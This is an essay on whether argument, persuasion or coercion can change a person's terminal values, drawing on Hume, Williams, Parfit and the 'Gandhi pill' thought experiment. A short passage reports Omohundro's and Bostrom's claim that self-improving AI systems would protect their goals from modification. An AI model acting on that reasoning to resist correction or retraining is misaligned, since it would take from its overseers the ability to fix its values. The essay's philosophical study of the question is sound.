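# Changing Terminal Values: What Argument, Persuasion and Coercion Can Do, and When a Change May Be Forced

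## Terminal values and the ways they can be changed

A terminal value, which philosophers also call a final or ultimate end, is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants because it leads to something else they want, which is how most people want money. Many disagreements about what people should want concern instrumental values, and better information can often settle them. Disagreements about terminal values are harder to settle. Parents, clinicians, judges and reformers all meet people whose terminal values seem to them dangerous or cruel, and they have to decide whether any method could change those values and whether they may use it. The subject draws on ethics, psychology, law and the theory of practical reason, which studies how people reason about what to do.

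One example is a man who values his family's honour as an end in itself. A neighbour has insulted the family in public, and the man is ready to respond with violence. He expects neither money nor safety from it. He knows that the neighbour's brothers may kill him or a court may imprison him, and he thinks honour is worth the risk. His value therefore endangers him, the neighbour and anyone who joins the feud that could follow. In other respects he is ordinary: he holds a job, understands the law and can explain himself. His mother, his doctor and a judge might all wish he cared less about honour, though for different reasons and with different powers to do something about it.

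The value itself is not strange. The philosopher William Frankena's unusually full list of things that are good for their own sake includes good reputation, honour and esteem, along with knowledge, friendship and peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reproduces the list.

### Asking "what for?"

The usual way to find a terminal value is to keep asking what a thing is for until there is no further answer. David Hume gave the classic example in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. A man says he exercises to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. He might also say that he needs health for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys him pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure. One want can therefore serve two ends at once. Hume thought that such a chain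 of reasons could not run on for ever: "Something must be desirable on its own account".

Some philosophers have doubted this. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, held that what is an end in one setting is a means in another, so a fixed list of ends is a mistake. Monroe Beardsley went further, arguing that nothing has value except through its relation to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a thing can be both a means and an end, which is enough of an answer for practical purposes. The man with the insulted family may well find that honour brings him customers and good marriages for his daughters, but his honour is still a terminal value if he would want it without these benefits.

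Market researchers turned the "what for?" procedure into an interview technique called laddering. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes an interviewer who keeps asking "Why is that important to you?" In a study of salty snacks, one woman preferred flavoured chips for their strong taste. She said the strong taste made her eat less, which kept her from getting fat and gave her a better figure. Her final reason was that a better figure helped her self-esteem.

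Reynolds and Gutman also report two problems with such interviews. Some respondents cannot say why a thing matters to them because they have never thought about it. The interviewer then asks what would happen without it, and they can usually give a reason. Others find the subject too personal, and they repeat themselves in new words, fall silent or start criticising the interview. Failure to give a further reason is therefore weak evidence that the interviewer has reached a terminal value. When the man says that honour "just matters", he may have no further reason, or he may be unwilling to tell a stranger that he dreads his uncles' contempt.

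A better test is to remove the supposed benefits one at a time and see whether the want survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates this with someone who wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected the drug to kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. His wish for her to live does not depend on further consequences in this way. Other values can still outweigh it. He would let her die if saving her somehow destroyed the Earth, but her life would still be a terminal value of his. Similarly, the man might spare the neighbour to save his own child and still want honour for its own sake, which would only show that he has more than one terminal value.

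In the honour case, a questioner could ask whether the man would still want to answer the insult if it lost his family no business or marriages and invited no further attacks, or if his uncles told him to let it go. If the wish fades at any of these steps, he valued honour at least partly for the sake of something else. The questioner must keep other people in the imagined case, because honour consists partly in standing among them, and removing them would remove the honour itself along with its benefits.

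A value that depends on other people can still be terminal, so this dependence doesn't show that the man "really" wants the neighbours' good opinion. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) separates intrinsic value from final value. A thing has intrinsic value, in the strict sense the paper takes from G. E. Moore, if its value depends only on its internal properties. It has final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. All its special value comes from its history, but people may still treasure it for itself. Family honour could likewise depend on other people and still be valued for its own sake.

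A more cynical objection is that he only wants to feel proud. Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection with the example of a mother who pushes her son out of the path of a truck and dies. She cannot have been aiming at her own later happiness. If the objector replies that she acted because the choice felt important to her, that reply describes how the decision felt as she made it, not what she was trying to bring about. Much the same applies to a man who expects to die avenging his father.

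None of these tests is conclusive. Yudkowsky thinks that people do not know their own values and can discover them only through error-prone inquiry. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, which defines the term with artificial agents in mind, adds that nobody knows how far the concept applies to living things. Calling a value terminal is best treated as a finding about one person that further questions could overturn. The finding also concerns only motives, so honour may be terminal for this man and still not be worth wanting.

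### Three uses of the term

Philosophers use the definition above. Psychologists and decision theorists use the same or similar terms to mean other things, and much of the evidence on changing values comes from their research.

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a terminal value as a desirable end state of existence and an instrumental value as a desirable mode of behaviour. His survey lists eighteen of each, including freedom, salvation and family security as terminal values, and honesty, courage and obedience as instrumental ones. People rank the items on each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. The two lists separate states of the world from ways of acting, which is different from separating ends from means. Many people are honest even when it gains them nothing, so for them honesty is a final end, although it is on the instrumental list. Others want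 a comfortable life, which is on the terminal list, mainly so that they can get on with their work.

There is some evidence that Rokeach's division reflects a pattern in people's answers. Posner and Munson (1980), in *The Factorial Validity of a Modified Rokeach Value Survey*, had students, parents, businessmen and members of the general public rate the items instead of ranking them, and found two distinct categories of value in every sample. But this pattern cannot show that any respondent wants any item for its own sake. Family honour is also not on the list, so the man would have to express it through "social recognition", "self-respect" or "family security", and someone with different motives might rank those three the same way.

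Decision theorists start from outcomes. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Yudkowsky, who identifies terminal values with the utility function U, gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. He believes she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, and he gives it to her. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, and the two probabilities were swapped, he would withhold the drug even though U had not changed. On this picture, instrumental values change when beliefs about what leads to what change.

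The numbers come from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery ticket with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. This scale applies only to her, so without further assumptions such numbers can't show that the man wants his honour more than the neighbour wants his life.

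A utility function is also limited evidence of a person's ends. Arbital's *Utility function* points out that an agent can behave exactly as some function would predict without having any such function in mind. A utility function assigns a single number to an outcome with several parts, such as "neighbour dead, honour restored, himself in prison", and that number does not reveal which part the man wants for its own sake. Decision theorists disagree about whether to distinguish means from ends. Leonard Savage's theory separates acts from the ultimate outcomes that people care about, whereas Richard Jeffrey's treats both as propositions that a person finds more or less desirable.

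Evidence about a terminal value in one of these senses may therefore settle nothing about the others. Rokeach ran experiments meant to shift people's rankings, and a person who moves "equality" up the list may have acquired a new end or may only have learned that equality serves an old one. Choices are no more reliable as evidence. Suppose the man stops caring about honour but still attacks the neighbour because he now fears that his uncles will disown him. He has lost a final end, but an observer would see no difference. Or suppose he becomes convinced that a public apology would restore the family's honour better than an attack would. He gives up the attack, but his final end hasn't changed.

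### Ways of changing what someone wants

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by offering reasons they can weigh and reject. For example, a woman who thinks her father should stop driving shows him his eye test results and listens to his answer.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. The daughter manipulates her father if she waits until he is tired and lonely and then tells him that his late wife would have been ashamed of him. Reynolds and Gutman describe a milder professional version, which they call the most dangerous of their techniques. An interviewer loosens up a reluctant respondent by confessing something personal, which is typically made up.

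Coercion is getting someone to comply by force or the threat of harm. A big boy coerces a small one when he threatens to hit him unless he hands over his lunch money. The definition covers only compliance because coercion can leave a person's values unchanged. The small boy still wants his money as much as he did before.

Direct alteration changes a value by acting on the body or brain. Ethicists worry about cases involving drugs and electrical stimulation, but alcohol is a more familiar example. Three glasses of wine can make a reserved person want company for its own sake, at least temporarily.

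A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wants to be rid of the craving has one. Second-order desires bear on whether a method of changing someone's values is acceptable. The man whose family was insulted may secretly wish that he could hear the insult and shrug, in which case helping him do so would serve part of what he wants. If he is glad to be a man who cannot let an insult pass, the same help would go against both his desire to respond and his desire to stay that way.

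An uncle might persuade the man that their grandfather's honour lay in keeping his word and never in fighting. A cousin might play on his guilt about his children, a judge might threaten him with twenty years in prison, or a doctor might give him a drug that dulls his anger. The neighbour may live in each case, but only some of these methods would leave the man with a different terminal value. The judge's threat, for example, could keep the peace for decades while he wants revenge as much as before.

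### The order of the judgement

Anyone judging a proposal to change this man does best to ask first whether his value is terminal, because the answer may make the rest of the assessment unnecessary. If he defends the family's honour only because he believes thieves pick on families who look weak, then his belief about thieves is the thing to change.

If the value is terminal, the next question is whether anything can change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* traces to Hume the view that people reason about the means to their ends and take the ends themselves as given. If that is right, argument can do little to change a terminal value, and the other methods begin to look attractive. But a method can work and still be unacceptable. A drug might succeed where the uncle's arguments fail and still be wrong to give the man without his consent.

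The change might be for the man's own sake or for his neighbour's. Interfering with him against his will for his own good is paternalism, which needs a defence that protecting the neighbour does not. Protecting the neighbour may not require changing the man's values, since a locked door or a court order might be enough.

Finally, someone has to decide, and each candidate has a different weakness. The judge can order the man's detention but has known him for only an afternoon. The doctor can treat him but may be too quick to regard a value the doctor doesn't share as an illness. His mother knows him best but may think the neighbour deserves to be harmed.

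## Why a terminal value seems out of reach of argument

Suppose the man with the insulted family has answered every "what for?" and still wants honour for its own sake, and his mother then tries to reason with him. Many philosophers think she must fail unless she appeals to something else he wants. The doctrine behind this view is called instrumentalism. Christoph Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the claim that people's choice of means can be more or less rational but their ends cannot. He gives it the Latin motto *De finibus non est disputandum*, "there is no disputing about ends".

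### Hume's argument

The classic argument that reasoning alone cannot supply an end comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He says people reason in two ways. They work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and they learn from experience what causes what. Arithmetic alone does not move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt, and the total would not interest him if he had no wish to pay. Knowledge of causes is closer to action, but if a person cares about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other changes nothing he does. So people can find out by reasoning what is true and which means will serve an end, but these truths move them only if they already want something.

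Hume argues that reasoning alone cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can oppose an impulse. He holds that anything able to restrain a man's anger could also, on its own, move him to act. Since reasoning alone cannot move him to act, it cannot restrain his anger. Hume's remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" comes from this argument.

Hume also argues that passions, unlike beliefs, cannot be false. A belief is false if the world is not as the belief represents it, but a passion does not represent anything. Anger is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Hume concludes that someone who would let the whole world perish to avoid a scratched finger need not be making a mistake in reasoning. He says the same about a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, so he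 is not recommending selfishness.

This leaves two openings for argument. A passion can rest on a belief in something that does not exist, and a person can choose means that will not work. In Hume's example, someone who wants a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops wanting it as soon as he is shown that he is mistaken. If the man learns that his neighbour never spoke the insult, his anger should stop in the same way. But if the neighbour did say it, and the man knows what revenge will achieve and what he will lose by it, Hume would find no mistake left to correct. *Concerning Moral Sentiment* contrasts Oedipus, who might have spared his father had he recognised him, with Nero, who killed his mother knowing everything relevant, so that it is hard to think of a further fact that would have stopped him.

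Hume can also explain why people often believe that reason has overcome a passion. Some desires, such as kindness to children, can be so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. When a father who is furious with his child calms down after his wife talks to him, Hume would say that his affection for the child overcame his anger, and that her words only reminded him of that affection.

In *Moral Motivation*, Michael Huemer rejects this picture. He holds that reason sometimes produces moral judgements that can move people to act independently of their desires. If so, the mother might bring her son to see that killing over an insult is wrong, and this judgement could stop him whatever he wanted. A follower of Hume will reply that a calm desire to do right must have stopped him. Introspection can hardly settle this, since both sides expect the experience to feel much the same.

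Instrumentalists accept only one standard, "take the necessary means to your ends." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is itself a norm, and that people who ignore it are open to criticism whether or not they want to follow it. Instrumentalists therefore have to explain why there could be no norms for ends. Some philosophers go further and doubt that a person has any reason to take the means to an end that is not worth achieving. A consistent sceptic could reject the norm about means as well, which may have been Hume's own position.

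Derek Parfit thought an end could be irrational without resting on a false belief. His example, quoted in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that such a man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. Even if Parfit is right, it may be impossible to talk the man out of his indifference. A mother who wants her son to stay out of prison needs to know whether criticism would change his end, and she can't learn that from a proof that the end deserves criticism.

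### Williams and the missing motive

Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, turned Hume's thought into a claim about what it is to have a reason. He begins with a person's "motivational set", which contains everything that can move that person to act, including loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value things, as well as desires. None of these has to be selfish. An internal reason is one that the person could reach by sound deliberation from this set. An external reason would apply to people whatever their motives were. In a later essay, *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams summed up his position as the view that "there are only internal reasons for action".

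People can be wrong about their internal reasons. In one of Williams's examples, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has none. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, because he lacks a fact. An adviser can therefore be right to insist on a reason that the other person denies. When a doctor tells an apparently indifferent patient that he has reason to take his medicine, the doctor may be assuming that at some level the patient must want to be well.

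Williams's main example concerns family honour. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave comes from a line of soldiers and his family urge him to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. His relatives might still say that there is a reason for him to enlist, even after accepting that no motive of his could lead him to do so. Williams asks what they could mean by this.

Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to help explain what that person does. Suppose family honour gives Owen an external reason to enlist, one that applies even while he has no wish to. That reason could not explain his enlisting by itself, because it was supposed to apply before he had any wish to enlist. His coming to believe in the reason might explain why he enlists, but a man who believes that family honour gives him a reason to act already has a motive,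 and so an internal reason. The defender of external reasons therefore has to show how Owen could reach that belief by deliberating correctly, and not just by being moved by his family's rhetoric. But correct deliberation has to start from some motive. If Owen has a suitable one, his reason was internal from the beginning, and if he has none, Williams sees nothing for the deliberation to start from.

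Unlike Owen, the man who wants revenge does care about honour. His mother tells him that the neighbour's life is a reason to hold back. If he has any sympathy for the neighbour, or wants his children to grow up with a father at home, she may well be right, and she can appeal to those concerns. If nothing he cares about supports sparing the neighbour, then on Williams's view he has no reason to do it, and accusing him of irrationality is "bluff". She can still call him cruel or selfish, and Williams thinks such criticisms can be perfectly sensible, but they may give him no reason to change.

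This conclusion still leaves some hope for argument. Williams warns that we can seldom be sure a person has no motive from which the deliberation could start. He also counts imagination as part of deliberation and draws no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion, which leaves room for reasoning that revises an end. Saying that no argument could change the man's mind is therefore a large claim about all of his motives, and a judge who has known him for an afternoon has little basis for it.

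Williams's opponents, called externalists, typically agree that a person must be able to acquire the motive to act by reflecting on the reason, but they deny that this reflection has to draw on an earlier motive. Some of them, including T. M. Scanlon, compare intentions with beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man who sees good evidence that his neighbour was abroad on the day of the insult comes to believe it, and nobody asks which desire made him believe it. Perhaps his intentions can respond to his judgements about reasons in the same way. Williams considered a related proposal, that every rational person has a general disposition to do whatever he believes there is reason to do. He replied that this only postpones the problem, because it doesn't explain what a person believes when he believes there is a reason.

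The disagreement matters less to the mother than to the judge. An externalist could explain to her son why the neighbour's life matters and still leave him unmoved. The externalist could then say that he had failed to respond to a reason, whereas Williams could say only that he was cruel, and this difference affects blame. The legal philosopher John Gardner quotes a passage in which Williams notes that we blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motive to care about her. Williams argues that if blame requires reasons and all reasons are internal, there is something suspect about blame, but Gardner rejects this conclusion.

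### An argument that stops the revenge

Argument can still prevent violence without touching anyone's terminal values. Suppose that restored honour is worth 10 to the man. Revenge would restore it with probability p, and would cost him 6 for certain in danger, prison and harm to his children. Refraining is worth 0. The expected value of revenge is then:

EV(revenge) = 10p − 6

He will take revenge if he thinks p is higher than 0.6. At first he puts it at 0.8, so revenge is worth 2 and he decides to attack. Then an uncle tells him that the neighbour was drunk, and that people in the district have lately laughed at men who attacked drunks. The man lowers his estimate to 0.5, which makes revenge worth −1, and he stays at home. His ends are unchanged, since honour is still worth 10 to him.

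Hume allows this sort of argument, and it may save the neighbour's life. But if a cousin convinces the man next week that the neighbour was sober, his estimate may go back to 0.8 and he will want to attack again. If he had instead come to care less about honour, so that it was worth only 7 to him, revenge at p = 0.8 would be worth 5.6 − 6 = −0.4, and he would stay at home even after hearing the cousin. Until the cousin speaks, the neighbour cannot tell from the man's behaviour whether he has changed his estimate or come to care less about honour.

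The uncle also needs to know exactly what his nephew wants. Hume observed that when someone injured him, he often wished that person harm, apart from any advantage to himself. Suppose the nephew feels this too, and values the neighbour's suffering at 7, in addition to any honour he regains. The value of revenge is then 10p + 7 − 6 = 10p + 1, which is positive even when p is zero. Nothing the uncle can tell him about local opinion will be enough to dissuade him. The uncle would do better to check whether the neighbour really spoke the insult.

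### "It was instrumental all along"

Suppose that after a year of talks with his uncle, the man no longer cares about honour at all. Argument seems to have changed a terminal value. A common reply is that the value must have been instrumental all along.

People in online forums have argued both sides of this. One defender of the reply argued that any argument about what to value must assume some value, because nobody can derive a system of values from a neutral starting point. If argument alone changed a value, the value may have been instrumental, or it may have conflicted with another value and the argument exposed the conflict. It may also have concerned something that does not exist, as when someone stops believing in God and loses some religious values too. Even then, the defender suggested, those values had probably served a deeper desire for self-respect.

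An opponent answered that this treats people's values as much more coherent than they are, and that nobody can be rational while treating their own terminal values as immune to argument. Someone else, who had once regarded freedom as sacred, reported coming to value hierarchy and social order as well, apparently through legitimate moral argument alone. They admitted that a victim of brainwashing would say the same, and suspected that the values people call terminal are often not so fundamental.

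Whether the reply describes a discovery depends on what evidence could count against it. Suppose that before the year of talks the uncle had asked the man to imagine honour without the customers, marriages and safety it brought, and the man had still wanted it. Anyone who now says that he valued honour only as a means to something else should be able to name that further end and find independent signs of it. Perhaps he had always wanted to live as his dead father would have wished, and gave up honour when he learned that his father had hated feuds. If he has since taken up his father's trade and started visiting his grave, that is some evidence of an end that the earlier questions missed.

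But if the only evidence for a further end is that the argument worked, the reply has made "terminal" mean "beyond the reach of argument". No evidence could then refute the claim that argument never changes a terminal value. The claim would also be useless to the mother, who would have to argue with her son to find out whether his value was terminal in this sense. The appeal to self-respect carries the same risk, because almost any value can be redescribed as a way of respecting oneself.

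The forum defence also leaves more room for argument than the slogan suggests. If a man wants two things for their own sake, learns from an argument that he cannot have both, and gives one up, the value he loses was terminal. He gave it up because of his other value, as Hume would expect, but that does not show that the lost value was a means to anything.

False beliefs raise a similar problem. The man may want his neighbour's suffering for its own sake. When he learns that the neighbour was abroad on the day of the insult, he stops wanting it, so learning a fact seems to have removed a terminal value. A follower of Hume could reply that the man really wanted whoever insulted the family to suffer, and that only the target has changed. That is plausible here, and we could check it by seeing whether he looks for the real culprit. The same reply is harder to apply to a believer who loses her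 faith and never looks for another god to obey.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating an instrumental value as terminal. In a quarrel, they may be tempted to call the value terminal to protect it from criticism, and they may come to believe it. A man who says that honour "just matters" could be doing this, so it is worth trying an argument on him even if he says there is nothing to discuss.

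### Why Gandhi refuses the pill

A person may also have a positive reason to resist a change in his values, whatever the method. In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, the pseudonymous writer erratio (2010) imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi while leaving his other values alone. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want his future self to do things he now finds abhorrent. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* sets out the reasoning: Gandhi expects that the pill would make him want to kill, that he would then kill, and that more people would die, which he regards as bad. He has to choose by the values he has now, even though his future self might be content.

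In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it would work against everything it had originally wanted. Bostrom adds that the argument covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals as it learns.

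The argument allows that someone may accept a change of values if he gets enough in return. The man might be offered a pill that would end his concern for honour. At p = 0.8, revenge is worth 2 to him. After taking the pill he would stay at home, which his present values put at 0, so by those values he would lose 2. He would therefore refuse the pill if he were offered nothing else. If his mother offered to pay for his daughter's schooling in return, and this were worth 3 to him, he would gain 1 by accepting. He would need more if he expected further insults. If avenging those were worth another 5 to him, he would want more than 7. He would need less if his uncle had already persuaded him to lower p to 0.5, because he would then ignore this insult with or without the pill, and would lose nothing over it by taking the pill.

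Gandhi might also take a pill that made him more willing to murder if he were paid enough. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, supposes that Gandhi would turn down $1 million for the full pill, but might accept $1 million for one that made him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and could perhaps save some lives by giving the money to charity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gandhi counts every death as −1, that the full pill would lead him to kill 50 people, and that $1 million would save 10. Taking the full pill then has a value of 10 − 50 = −40. If the weak pill adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of a single killing, taking it has a value of 10 − 0.01 = 9.99, so he should take it. On the same figures, he should take even the full pill for $6 million, which would save 60 people.

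Many pacifists would refuse to make this calculation. A man who believes that he must never kill, whatever good it might do, would not trade his pacifism for any benefit, so he might turn down even the weak pill. His refusal is absolute because of what he values, and the general argument about pills does not require an absolute refusal.

Alexander is mainly concerned with what happens after the first pill. Suppose each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop at five pills, but after taking them he has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance to kill and doesn't mind going down to 90, and so on until he is killing everyone in sight. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit in advance, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five pills.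 Without such a commitment, a person who would refuse a large change may accept it in small steps, and a patient mother or a gang recruiter could make use of this.

The argument also assumes that the person can foresee the change and knows how to prevent it. Arbital distinguishes wanting to keep one's preferences from having the skill to keep them. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. Many people travel, study and start families even though they know these experiences change what people care about. The Gandhi argument applies better to a clear-headed person who knows what a pill will do than to a nineteen-year-old leaving for university.

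It also fits arguments less well than pills. The man may refuse to see a priest because he is afraid he will come home ready to forgive. But once he is listening, he has to consider whether what the priest says is true, and the effect on his honour is not evidence for or against it.

### When an agent would accept a change

A person's present values sometimes favour changing one of them, most simply when another value outweighs it. Erratio's second character, Charlie, is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless. He would refuse a pill that cured him because he thinks it would leave him with the delusion that everything is fine. The commenter Alicorn replied that Charlie could be persuaded if he had a strong enough competing value, such as concern for the family his depression was hurting. A clinician could use this approach without first convincing Charlie that life has meaning.

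Two people might also gain by trading values. Another comment on erratio's post describes Alex, a talented painter who cares only about how much good music exists, and Beth, a talented composer who cares only about how many good paintings exist. Suppose each can produce ten good works a year in their own art and two in the other. With their original values, Alex writes two pieces of music and Beth paints two paintings. If they exchange values, Alex paints ten paintings and Beth writes ten pieces, so each gets five times as much of what they originally wanted.

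The trade is risky if they cannot change their values at the same moment. If Alex changes first and Beth backs out, both will paint, and the music that Alex used to care about will not exist. They could get the same result without changing their values by agreeing that Alex will paint and Beth will compose. Trading values is worth the trouble only if they cannot rely on each other's promises. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their goals openly could use this ability to enforce deals.

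Some commitments work only if they are sincere. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the point that an agent in a conflict may gain by coming to value retribution, even retribution that harms the agent itself, and letting its opponents know. Suppose a shepherd loses 3 each time someone robs him and would lose 6 by hunting down a thief. If he cares only about his losses, he never hunts anyone. The thieves know this and rob him five times a year, so he loses 15. If he comes to want revenge for its own sake, and everyone can see that he means it, there may be only one robbery. He then loses 3 to the robbery and 6 to the hunt. That total of 9 leaves him better off by 6, without counting any pleasure in revenge. If he only pretended to want revenge, he would do worse, because he wouldn't hunt the first thief who tested him.

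Olle Häggström (2020) announced a paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy on a similar problem for machines. In their story, a machine gives itself a very strong aversion to yielding to blackmail and makes sure that potential blackmailers know. Bostrom describes an agent that makes keeping its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it.

These cases also show another way "instrumental all along" can be mistaken. The shepherd had an instrumental reason to acquire his taste for revenge, but he now wants revenge for its own sake. If the police later stop robbery, he loses the original benefit but may keep the taste. Family honour could have a similar history, although that would be hard to establish for any particular man. His mother could prove to him that feuds no longer protect anyone, and he might agree but still want to fight.

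Finally, people can have second-order desires to be different. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goals include becoming motivated by compassion. He also describes people who do not particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Some may want to become people who care about someone in that way, while others may want the experience and role of a parent, which requires the new value.

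A desire of this kind can reverse the man's decision about the pill. At p = 0.8, he loses 2 by giving up revenge. If he has long wished he could shrug off insults, and becoming that way is worth 4 to him, he gains 2 overall and should take the pill without payment. If he is instead proud of being unable to let an insult pass, and keeping that trait is worth 4 to him, he will want more than 6 to take the pill. His mother may not know which desire he has, and he may never have told anyone.

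## How reasoning can revise an end

The shepherd who acquires a taste for revenge and the Gandhi who refuses a pill both ask whether a new value would serve the values they already have, but not whether those values are worth having. Several philosophers think people can reason about that too, and they describe quite different ways of doing it. Critics have refuted instrumentalism many times over the past few decades. Candace Vogler infers from this that it must still rest on a compelling insight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* reports. Anyone who says that reasoning revised an end therefore has to answer the suspicion that some other desire caused the change.

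### Making a vague end definite

Aristotle said that people deliberate about means and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*, which Millgram (2001) collected in *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*. Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson are the main sources of the idea that people reason about an end by making it more definite, which philosophers call specification.

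Some ends are too vague to act on. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system in which a passenger would sit down, enter a destination and arrive without stopping or changing vehicles. Millgram (2008) points out in *Specificationism* that someone who loves this idea must finish deciding what he wants built before he can ask a supplier to bid for even one part.

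Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle allows for reasoning about ends. A drug is a means to pain relief because it causes a result the patient has already settled on. Other things contribute to an end by being part of it, as good conversation is part of a good dinner party. Wiggins reads Aristotle as holding that working out what an end consists in is an intellectual problem, and so a matter for practical wisdom.

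In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends or two norms. Roughly, a new end specifies an old one if achieving the new end would always achieve the old one too, and if the new end adds relevant detail about what to do, when, how or for whom. Specifying an end differs from deduction, because the old end does not settle which details to add, and from a search for means. Richardson also denies that the ends people start with must apply to every possible act. A man who believes in answering insults can therefore decide, without contradicting himself, that his belief never covered insults from drunks.

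In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson says that a person choosing between possible versions of an end should prefer the one that best fits all of his other ends. Garver retells one of Richardson's cases in a review of his book *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*. Someone wants his country to be secure, which depends mostly on other people. As he thinks about what he himself can do, he comes to choose courageous acts for their own sake. In another case, someone sets out to become a doctor, learns more about medicine, and finds law school increasingly attractive. This person replaces the original end with one that now looks better, rather than refining it.

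The man with the insulted family could specify his end too. He wants to uphold the family's honour, and he has assumed that this means hurting anyone who insults it. His uncle suggests that honour means keeping one's word and providing for one's dependants, whatever the neighbours say. The man considers how well each version fits with the other things he cares about. The violent one will probably leave his children without a father, while his uncle's fits with his children, his trade and his memories of his grandfather. If he adopts his uncle's version, a broken promise will shame him more than an unanswered insult. He would then have changed his mind about what honour is, which goes further than learning that an apology would restore his standing.

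Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, doubts that such thinking reaches the end itself. Someone choosing a tie to go with his suit may never ask whether he should wear the suit. In the same way, the man can choose between versions of honour without asking whether honour is worth having. Hume could add that "fit" with his other ends is just the influence of his other desires, chiefly his love for his children. Both points seem right, but they matter little to the neighbour, who is much safer next to a man who wants to keep his word.

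A more serious limit is that the end has to be vague to begin with. If the man has always wanted the neighbour's blood in particular, keeping promises won't achieve that, and his uncle is asking him to exchange one end for another. The uncle could find out whether the end is vague by asking him about an ancestor who let an insult pass. If the man admires that ancestor, his idea of honour probably allows more than one version. He may also refuse to discuss it. Garver suggests that some people prefer to hold their ends without reasons, because an end that rests on reasons can later be revised.

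### When two ends conflict

Sometimes a person can't revise an end in a way that leaves their other ends intact. *Ends in deliberation* (Richardson, 1994) allows that people have many ends and that these conflict, which raises the question of which should give way. Suppose a man wants to avenge his family and to be at home while his children grow up. He wants each as an end in itself, but he can't have both.

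One way to revise an end by reasoning is to make one's desires as coherent as possible. The philosopher Michael Smith holds that such systematic reasoning can create new desires that do not derive from old ones, and destroy existing ones. Because each change seems rationally required, the person regards the new set of desires as better, not merely different. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, quotes Smith's view and raises two difficulties. The first is that a person can conclude that she ought to change a desire without changing it. For example, a woman might realise that her concern for her appearance gets in the way of her deeper commitment to equality, and conclude that she ought to care less about her appearance. That conclusion could prompt a change, but she may go on caring as much as before.

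Callard's other difficulty is how to decide which value to give up. Suppose someone hates M and then discovers that her end E requires it. She would become equally coherent by embracing M or by giving up E. If she keeps E because it matters more to her, she is only working out the consequences of values she already had. If nothing in her values favours E, her choice is arbitrary.

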